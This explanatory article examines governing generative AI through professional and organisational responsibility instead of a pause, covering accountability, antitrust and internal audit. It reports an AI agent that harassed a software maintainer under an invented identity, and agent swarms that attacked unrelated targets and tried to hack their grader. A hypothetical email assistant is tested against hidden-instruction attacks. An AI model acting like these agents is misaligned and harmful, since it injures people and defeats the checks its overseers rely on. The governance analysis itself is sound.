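# Organisational and professional responsibility as a way to govern generative AI

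## What organisational and professional responsibility means

Governing generative AI through organisational and professional responsibility means relying on the companies that build and use it, and on the people who work in them, to answer for what they do with it. Companies have internal controls such as risk officers, audits, safety policies and boards, while codes of ethics, registers, licences and disciplinary bodies apply to individual professionals. Some of these arrangements have legal backing, and others depend on goodwill. The idea is old in medicine, law and accounting. It became a distinct position in the debate over AI in 2023, when the British professional body for computing proposed it as an alternative to pausing development.

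### Generative AI and the chain behind it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or actions. Most of it runs on large models, which developers train on data instead of programming by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of development. Workers first collect and clean the data. The developer then trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Finally, engineers combine the model with other components, such as content filters and a chat window, to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around several models,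 such as GPT-5. Because no engineer writes the rule behind a particular answer, developers usually can't trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations use a model that someone else trained. This creates a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer (such as a bank, law firm or hospital) uses it in its own work or services, and a professional acts on the output. Other firms in the chain may adapt the model for a particular trade. Each of them can also change how the model behaves. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own, and that deployers and users often do not know about the ones others have added.

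### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter to the laboratories that train the largest models from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March, though BCS, the British computing body, says it was released on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

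The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

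The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than many people thought. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff explained that other AI research could continue, that people could keep using products already on the market, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". They suggested drawing the line by the amount of computation used in a training run, and conceded that the governance work they wanted would take longer than six months.

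Alongside the pause, the signatories called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, which has over 67,000 members, responded that development should continue, with independent audit, openness about how organisations build and use AI, and registered professionals to manage the risks. The two sides disagreed about whether to stop training, but much less about whether outsiders should check the work.

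### Responsibility, liability and accountability

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, distinguishes between responsibility, liability and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Responsibility is a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and it can be moral as well as legal. Liability means adverse legal consequences for something a person or organisation did or failed to do. Accountability is an expectation that guides people's conduct and lets them explain their decisions and act to improve after a bad outcome.

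According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Responsibility can also mean a duty that exists before any harm occurs, such as a clinician's duty to check a dose.

Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Negligence requires a failure to meet the standard expected of a person's profession or position. Queensborough Community College's teaching text *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* applies negligence to the services of computer professionals. When someone modifies software for a client, it applies strict liability to the program and negligence to the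 modifications. Much generative AI in professional use looks like this mixed case, and courts in different countries divide it differently.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of accountability than the OECD's, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator, board or professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the example of Magna Carta, under which any four of 25 elected barons could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by the threat of force. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. If a company published long explanations of its safety decisions but nobody could do anything about a bad one, it could count as accountable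 under the OECD's definition but not under Kun's. The stricter definition is more useful here because it separates mechanisms that can impose consequences from those that only provide information.

### Certificates, registers and licences

Professional bodies and governments give individuals several kinds of standing, which differ in what happens to a person whose standing is taken away.

A certificate shows that someone has learned or can do a particular thing. The only consequence of losing one is that the person can no longer claim it. Professional registration is a voluntary public listing of people who meet a body's standards. If the body removes someone from the list, that person may lose some clients but can go on practising. A licence is legal permission to do the work, so anyone who carries on after losing it is breaking the law.

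Labels such as "registration" are unreliable. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes registration as an assessment of existing skills against professional standards, and gives teaching, dentistry and law as professions where meeting such standards is compulsory. A dentist whom the regulator removes from the British register may not practise, so that registration is a licence, whereas the registration BCS offers to computing professionals is voluntary.

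Most of this is still at an early stage for AI work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an announcement from the British technology trade association techUK, lists the first-year tasks of a consortium that BCS chairs with support from the government's technology department, DSIT. The consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients. A later certification scheme would cover the people who check AI systems. The engineers who build the systems mostly work without a licence, though some writers have proposed one.

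### The problem of many hands

All of these mechanisms need somebody to hold to account, and in large organisations that person can be hard to find. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson, a political theorist, thought that the usual remedies of blaming whoever is in charge or the whole body distorted the idea of responsibility, and that it was better to ask what each person caused and whether that person acted willingly.

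That approach rules out some familiar excuses, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson (2017) observes in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is often no excuse either. An executive who rewards staff for finishing fast is responsible when they skip a safety step if the executive should have known such lapses were likely, even without foreseeing the exact step.

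Thompson admits that this approach has limits, because the harm in a large disaster can exceed the total that could fairly be blamed on the individuals involved. Thompson therefore proposes naming overseers in advance and giving them the specific job of monitoring how the organisation works and getting its defects fixed, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect it. However, overseers need inside knowledge, and people tend to acquire it by getting close to those they oversee, which can weaken the independence that overseers also need.

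Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in papers of 1994 and 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes several sources of the problem: companies in which no one person makes all the development decisions, separate teams writing separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds to the problem because many people have already worked on a pre-trained model before anyone builds it into a product. It also gives developers a new excuse. A developer who promises that a skin-cancer detector will be right 94% of the time can dismiss each missed cancer as one of the expected errors.

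The standard real case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she ignored them. Many people could have acted differently, and the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* warns against concluding that the programmer made serious mistakes and looking no further. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, the US Food and Drug Administration later restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, the kind of repair to the system that Thompson recommends.

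Several companies may contribute to a generative AI product, and they often cannot see what the others do. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" to describe how little each firm can see beyond its contractual partners. Drawing on earlier research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that model developers may have no data on real users, while the firms building on their models know little about the models' design. An update to the underlying model can also introduce errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so there may have been nothing for any single supplier to disclose. Moral responsibility requires knowledge,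 and several of the companies involved can lack that knowledge in good faith.

Researchers disagree about how far better rules can fix this. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through pre-trained models as a technical challenge that people can address. Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements no effort will produce accountability, because nobody in them can answer for the harm. Their test case is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One such agent, using an invented human identity, attacked a software project's maintainer online after the maintainer rejected its code. Its operator could not be identified. The researchers found 17 of their 20 warning conditions present. Their evidence of one incident, 15 papers and 27 interviews shows that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are. The argument also applies only while an arrangement stays the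 same. A rule that every agent must have an identifiable operator would change the arrangement, so the finding is a reason to decide who will answer for a system before anyone switches it on.

### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI assistant, built on another company's model, to draft medication orders from patients' notes. One child weighs 20 kilograms, but the note gives the weight in pounds, as 44, without the unit. The correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for this child. The assistant reads 44 as kilograms and drafts an order for 660 milligrams, which a busy clinician approves.

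The developer could have tested the model on missing and mixed units, published the failure rate, and warned customers against using it for dosing without an independent check. Its risk staff, its auditors, its contract with the hospital, or a product liability claim might hold it to that. BCS points out that medical devices already have to pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the rules for that kind of product. But that duty generally falls on whoever markets the tool for medical use, which may not be the company that trained the model.

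The hospital had the best chance of catching the error. A trial on its own old records would probably have turned up weights recorded in pounds. The hospital could also have made the unit a compulsory field, set the ordering software to block any dose above a ceiling for the child's age, and put one named person in charge of the assistant. Internal auditors and the board can hold managers to such measures before an error occurs, and a court can do so afterwards in a negligence case.

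The clinician could have looked at the child, doubted the 44 and redone the multiplication. A licensing body can discipline a clinician who did not, and a court can compare the conduct with the standard of care, the competence it expects of the profession. The clinician is also by far the easiest person to find. An article on AIhub describes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The article adds that people in that position also prevent most failures, but the AI gets the credit. If the only response is to punish the clinician, the next child's weight may still be recorded without a unit.

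A pause like the one in the 2023 letter would not have prevented this overdose, because it would not have applied to products already in use. A clinician's licence, meanwhile, does not affect what a developer trains next. Such different mechanisms can be compared by asking whom each one binds, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Some of the answers for the hospital case follow.

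| Mechanism | Whom it binds | Who checks | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician's licence | The clinician | The licensing body, often after a complaint | Discipline, up to loss of the right to practise |
| Voluntary register of AI engineers | Engineers who chose to join | The professional body | Removal from the list; the engineer can keep working |
| Hospital's internal audit | Managers and staff | Auditors who answer to the hospital | A critical report; the board decides what follows |
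| Negligence claim | Hospital, clinician or developer | A court, after the harm | Damages |
| Conformity assessment, if the assistant counts as a medical device | Whoever markets it for medical use | An approved outside body, except for the lowest-risk devices | No legal sale |

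## The case for responsibility instead of a pause, and the replies

In its 2023 paper, BCS objected to a pause on three grounds. It thought a pause was unrealistic because governments were unlikely to agree on one. It expected a pause to delay research that could help with climate change, hunger and disease. It also thought the effects would be "asymmetric", because some companies, researchers, criminal groups and countries would carry on and gain an advantage over those who stopped.

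The objection about research was weaker than it looked. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for a halt only to work on models more powerful than GPT-4, but BCS wrote as if they wanted to halt all AI research and development. BCS also observed that most of the AI having an impact at the time was "specific AI", built for a narrow task. A halt to training the largest general models would not have affected most of that work. The other objections, which question whether anyone could make the main players comply, are much harder to answer.

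### What BCS wanted instead

BCS wanted development to continue while organisations managed the risks. These organisations would tell the public how they build and use AI, obey existing law on privacy and intellectual property, and let independent auditors examine their processes and systems. AI products would carry clear labels and "health warnings" so that people could decide whether to consent before dealing with them. Companies would test new products in regulatory sandboxes, which are trials where a regulator supervises the product and works with its maker. Competent, registered professionals would build the systems, and better computing education would help the public judge the results. BCS regarded all these safeguards as governance that needed no technical breakthrough.

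Audits, sandboxes and monitored use all require whoever deploys the system to say what it is for, as BCS itself pointed out. This works for a hospital's dosing assistant but works badly for a general model, because the developer trains the model before most of its eventual users have decided what to do with it, and the pause letter was about training.

BCS also acknowledged that there were no independently accredited auditors or certification schemes for AI. Accreditation could not formally begin until international technical standards were ready, which BCS expected to take at least another 12 to 18 months. Many firms already sold audit-like services, but BCS described them as "no more regulated than AI development itself". The main alternative to a six-month pause would therefore need at least twice as long as the pause just to get started. It has taken longer than that, and in 2026 the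 consortium that BCS chairs was still working on its first-year tasks.

BCS said that sandboxes in the UK had brought products to market 40% faster than the normal regulatory route. That is a good reason for a company to take part, but it doesn't show that the products were any safer.

### The forecast behind the argument

BCS called it "somewhat misleading" to suggest that "too powerful" AI would emerge "in the next six months, or even six years". It saw ChatGPT and similar systems as a distraction from work on machine reasoning, and thought people credited them with reasoning because they sounded human.

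The six-month part of the forecast held up. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He thinks a pause then "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the dangers of advanced AI on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

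Six years from the BCS paper is 2029, but that part of the forecast already looks wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

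The concern extends well beyond one chief executive, who has commercial reasons to describe AI as powerful. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

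BCS never defined "too powerful", so nobody can judge exactly how accurate its forecast was. The rest of the argument depends on that forecast. If dangerous systems were more than six years away, standards bodies, auditors and a new profession could develop at their usual speed, but they turned out to have about half that time.

### Others who preferred guardrails

The Responsible AI Institute, which develops assessments of AI systems, took a similar position in 2023. On its behalf, Casovan and Shankar argued in *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause* that research would continue in secret, and that a pause could work only with strong government oversight, which was still at an early stage. Their examples of research that would be lost, such as predicting protein shapes and suggesting new drugs, were better than BCS's because some of that work does use cutting-edge generative models.

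Casovan and Shankar agreed with the pause letter's call for shared safety protocols, outside audits and certification. They also wanted legislation, including bans on particular harmful uses, such as making intimate deepfake images of people without consent. This weakens their objection about weak government oversight, since a government unable to enforce a pause would also struggle to enforce audits. Both organisations had a stake in the remedy, as the institute was developing a certification scheme and BCS registers professionals.

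In May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. BCS answered in July with an open letter. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", and its three short paragraphs contain no argument for that claim. The signatories, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, backed by a code of conduct and "fully resourced regulation".

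The letter had more than 1,370 signatures, according to Research Live's *AI a 'transformational force' not a threat, claims BCS letter*. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told the same outlet that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI. Licensing goes much further than the voluntary registration in the earlier BCS paper.

### How pause advocates replied

The Future of Life Institute denied that a pause would let other countries catch up. Its staff wrote that six months was too short for anyone else to reach the few leading developers. This is a fair answer for a six-month pause, but a pause long enough to finish the governance work would give rivals more time.

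The institute cited the precedent of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted experiments over safety fears, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they and government experts prohibited some experiments and designed rules for the rest. Great progress in biotechnology followed. The case shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and resume under rules. However, most of those biologists worked in universities and had no competing products to sell, so the case is weaker evidence about companies competing for a market.

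The institute's best reply was that the leading companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with each other in that race, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. On this view, each company's reluctance to stop alone is a reason to arrange a joint pause.

Practitioners were divided along similar lines. In ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, the technology lawyer Filip van Elsen argued that a pause would force companies to address their duty of care by giving them time to test more rigorously and take legal advice. The computer scientist Greg Benson called a pause "virtually impossible" because individuals could already build and run their own language models, and suggested restricting the industries and applications that use such models. His point about individuals is weaker against the proposed pause, which concerned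 training runs that only a handful of companies could afford.

### Critics of both sides

Some critics rejected the pause letter but did not want to leave matters to the companies. Within days, four researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They accused the letter's supporters of distracting people from harm that was already happening: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" also obscured who was to blame, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

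This sounds close to BCS's position, but Gebru and colleagues called for regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and would make builders answer for what their products put out. They did not trust technology executives, or academics who depended on the industry for money, to make these decisions. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies had taken. They also objected to treating speed as the only choice. A six-month delay would do little for an artist if the company then trained on the same pictures.

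Amnesty International took a softer line on companies in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*, which noted the irony that the executives warning of extinction were building the technology. It urged companies to begin human rights due diligence at once, which means looking for actual and potential harm, being open about it, and preventing or repairing it. The United Nations already had principles for this, so companies did not need to wait for new standards. But the proposal relied on companies to investigate themselves and on human rights groups to fill in where regulation was missing.

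The dispute over self-regulation returned in September 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing the industry down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Two companies in a race

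A simple game shows why companies find it hard to hold back voluntarily. Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to hurry or to be careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying any model that fails. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each company does overall.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 13 |
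| A hurries | A gets 13, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 10 by being careful and 13 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 4 by being careful and 6 by hurrying. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies hurry and get 6 each, although they would each get 10 if both were careful.

Now suppose that a company that hurries faces a penalty, such as a fine or a damages claim. If its rival is careful, hurrying brings 13 minus the penalty, which is worse than the 10 from being careful once the penalty is above 3. If its rival hurries, hurrying brings 6 minus the penalty, which is worse than the 4 from being careful once the penalty is above 2. So any penalty above 3 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2.5, one company would still hurry while the other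 was careful.

A company responds to the penalty it expects, which depends on its chance of getting caught. If auditors detect hurrying only one time in four, the fine has to be more than 12 to have the same effect. Changing a company's behaviour in this game therefore takes both audits and penalties.

Companies might not need a penalty to keep them from hurrying if they played the same game every year. Suppose each would respond to a rival's hurrying by hurrying in every later year. A company that hurried first would gain 3 in the first year and lose 4 in every later year, so it would do better to hold back unless it cared very little about the future. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and a one-year lead does not decide the race permanently. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* feared that automated research could sharply accelerate progress,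 in which case a short lead might matter a great deal.

Real companies do seem to feel this pressure. The same employees wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Even so, some companies have delayed models without waiting for their rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes an opposing force, a "race to the top". New recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. In the game, a reward for care worth more than 3 would work as well as a penalty. But the evidence for such a reward is mostly Amodei's own experience of hiring, and the same essay asks for legislation.

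By the logic of the game, BCS's objection about non-compliance also applies to its own alternative. BCS feared that a pause would bind only those who chose to comply, but the same is true of voluntary audits and a voluntary register. A company that skipped a demanding audit could release its model sooner, and a criminal group that ignored a pause would be unlikely to sign up to a code of ethics. BCS can fairly reply that an audit costs a company much less than stopping, so companies would be less tempted to cheat and a lighter penalty would be enough. That is true of a cheap audit, but companies would be nearly as tempted to avoid an audit that could delay a valuable model for months as they would be to avoid a pause.

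### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. Courts condemn some outright, such as price-fixing, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks anticompetitive at first sight, even if the motive is safety.

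Government guidance has also been missing. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a submission from the American technology think tank ITIF, the Biden administration withdrew the long-standing guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the very end of its term. The two agencies that enforce antitrust law did not ask for views on possible new guidance until February 2026.

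Amodei raised the legal problem in the September 2026 essay, writing that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, welcomed common federal safety requirements but disagreed about the waiver, saying "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google had already been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

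Less than a week after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money. Public support for an essay falls short of a binding deal, and the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement.

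The plaintiffs do not mind if a company slows down on its own. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same news report, quotes their objection that the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". This is nearly the argument for responsibility instead of a pause. It has the weakness shown in the game, because each company is still better off hurrying if individual accountability carries no penalty.

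US officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of firms that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). When AI companies sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

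Antitrust specialists saw less need for an exemption than Amodei did. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published the views of its expert panel, which includes former senior enforcers, in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. The Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and gave no count, so the result is a rough guide to professional opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller agreed that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

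Sharing test methods is probably much easier to defend than agreeing to hold back better models. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that safety could justify any loss of competition, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence. Professional codes are therefore subject to the same law as a joint pause. A statute requiring every developer to meet a standard, or to slow down, would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

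The US government has chosen voluntary responsibility for now. At the end of September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

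### Replacing, preparing for or triggering a pause

People who favour stronger responsibility can mean three things. One, which BCS and the Responsible AI Institute supported, is that it should replace a pause. For that to work, audits, standards and competent staff must keep the risks acceptable while models continue to improve, including risks that arise during training, before a model is used.

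Work on responsibility can also help prepare for a pause. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, rather than asking for an immediate one. One such tool is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Outside experts would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and could also check a promise to slow down. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, but evaluators can't catch a developer that refuses to let them in, so the problem of secret or foreign projects remains.

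Finally, a company can take responsibility for deciding when to pause. It might test each model for dangerous capabilities and promise to stop if it finds one it cannot control. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The company itself would make that judgment, when it had the most to lose by stopping. Unless someone outside the company can also order it to stop, the promise depends on the company's willingness to act on bad news.

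## Roles, risk management and internal audit within organisations

If a company promises to stop when a model looks dangerous, the people who test the model must be able to report bad news to someone with the power to stop it. Most listed companies and nearly all banks organise this with the three lines model, which separates the people who run an activity from those who oversee its risks, and both from independent internal auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could use this structure.

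### Who owns a risk and who checks the owner

The first line consists of the managers who build and run products. At a large technology company, the manager in charge of an AI product owns its risks, while at a research laboratory the senior researcher leading the project does. Owning a risk means identifying it, estimating its likelihood and severity, reducing it, and reporting what remains. Responsibility runs up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between several executives, because that dilutes it.

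The second line is the risk management team and legal and compliance staff. They give product managers expert help and draft policies for them, but they also monitor and challenge how the managers handle risk. The chief risk officer leads this work and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors are the third line. They assess the work of both the product managers and the risk staff, and take no part in building products. Their head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. This committee consists mainly of part-time directors who otherwise depend on executives for information. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive reports on how far the board can trust that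 assessment.

### Following one release

Suppose a developer plans to release an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The product manager sees a risk that a stranger could hide instructions in a message that make the assistant forward private mail. Engineers build a filter and test it with 1,000 such attacks, of which 20 get through. The manager could delay the release, but a 2% failure rate may seem good enough when the launch date is close.

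The risk team notices that the engineers who built the filter also wrote all the attacks. It asks people who have never seen the filter to write 500 new attacks, and 60 (12%) get through. The team objects to the release but cannot block it, because in Schuett's version risk staff can challenge decisions but not make them. If the product manager won't delay the release, the chief risk officer can take the figures to the chief executive, who can stop it, or to the board's risk committee.

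Internal auditors do not normally approve individual releases. They might examine last year's releases and find that product managers overruled the risk team three times without recording a reason. The chief audit executive would then tell the audit committee. The board could order the company to delay the email assistant until managers follow the procedure, or replace the chief executive. The product manager, the chief executive and the board can each stop the release, but risk staff and auditors have to persuade one of them to do so.

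Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a developer would release about three models between annual audits. A faster, more limited review takes six to eight weeks, still around half the time between releases. The paper suggests annual audits of things that change slowly, such as who has authority over a release, and more frequent audits of model tests.

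Internal audit can also delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work might have taken further weeks or months. Such a delay would be much like a pause, but only for one model at one company.

Auditors could also add credibility to a company's own promise to pause. Because a halt would be so costly, Schuett expects the people involved to be tempted to conclude that their safety measures are adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on their meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company was keeping its commitment or only completing the formalities.

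### How good the evidence is

The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model makes companies safer, but there seemed to be none.

Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The sample is small, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. Fraud is probably easier to audit than AI, because accountants have had decades to agree on what correct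 accounts look like.

Critics have identified several ways the three lines can fail. Product managers may earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge engineers, or may not realise that they see only what the engineers choose to show them. Each group may also assume that another will catch a fault, which recreates the problem of many hands that the three lines are meant to solve.

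Frontier developers have been slow to adopt these arrangements. As of 2024, Schuett found no public sign that they had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, though they may have had them under other names. By December 2025 they were commissioning outside tests of particular models and obtaining security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

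Checking governance alone would not be enough either. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling procedures in place before its 2017 data breach, but its staff left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. An auditor who had read only the policies might have found no problem. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the models, the systems around them and the decision-making together. They favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed, partly because few people know both auditing and AI, and partly because a developer can then keep its most sensitive material in-house.

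### Auditing a product before launch

"Internal audit" has a looser meaning in AI research, where it can be any audit by a company's own employees. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published the best-known procedure of this kind in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Auditors carry out the procedure's five stages alongside a product team during development and finish before launch, whereas outside auditors usually start after the product has affected people.

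| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which company principles apply | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who works on the product, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team has supplied its records, and ask for any that are missing | Audit checklist; model card, on the model's uses and performance; datasheet, on the origin of the data |
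| Testing | Try to make the product fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where it is called a failure modes and effects analysis. The design history file comes from the medical device industry. It collects the records of the whole process so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. This would help assign responsibility for AI failures, many of which are hard to trace to anyone.

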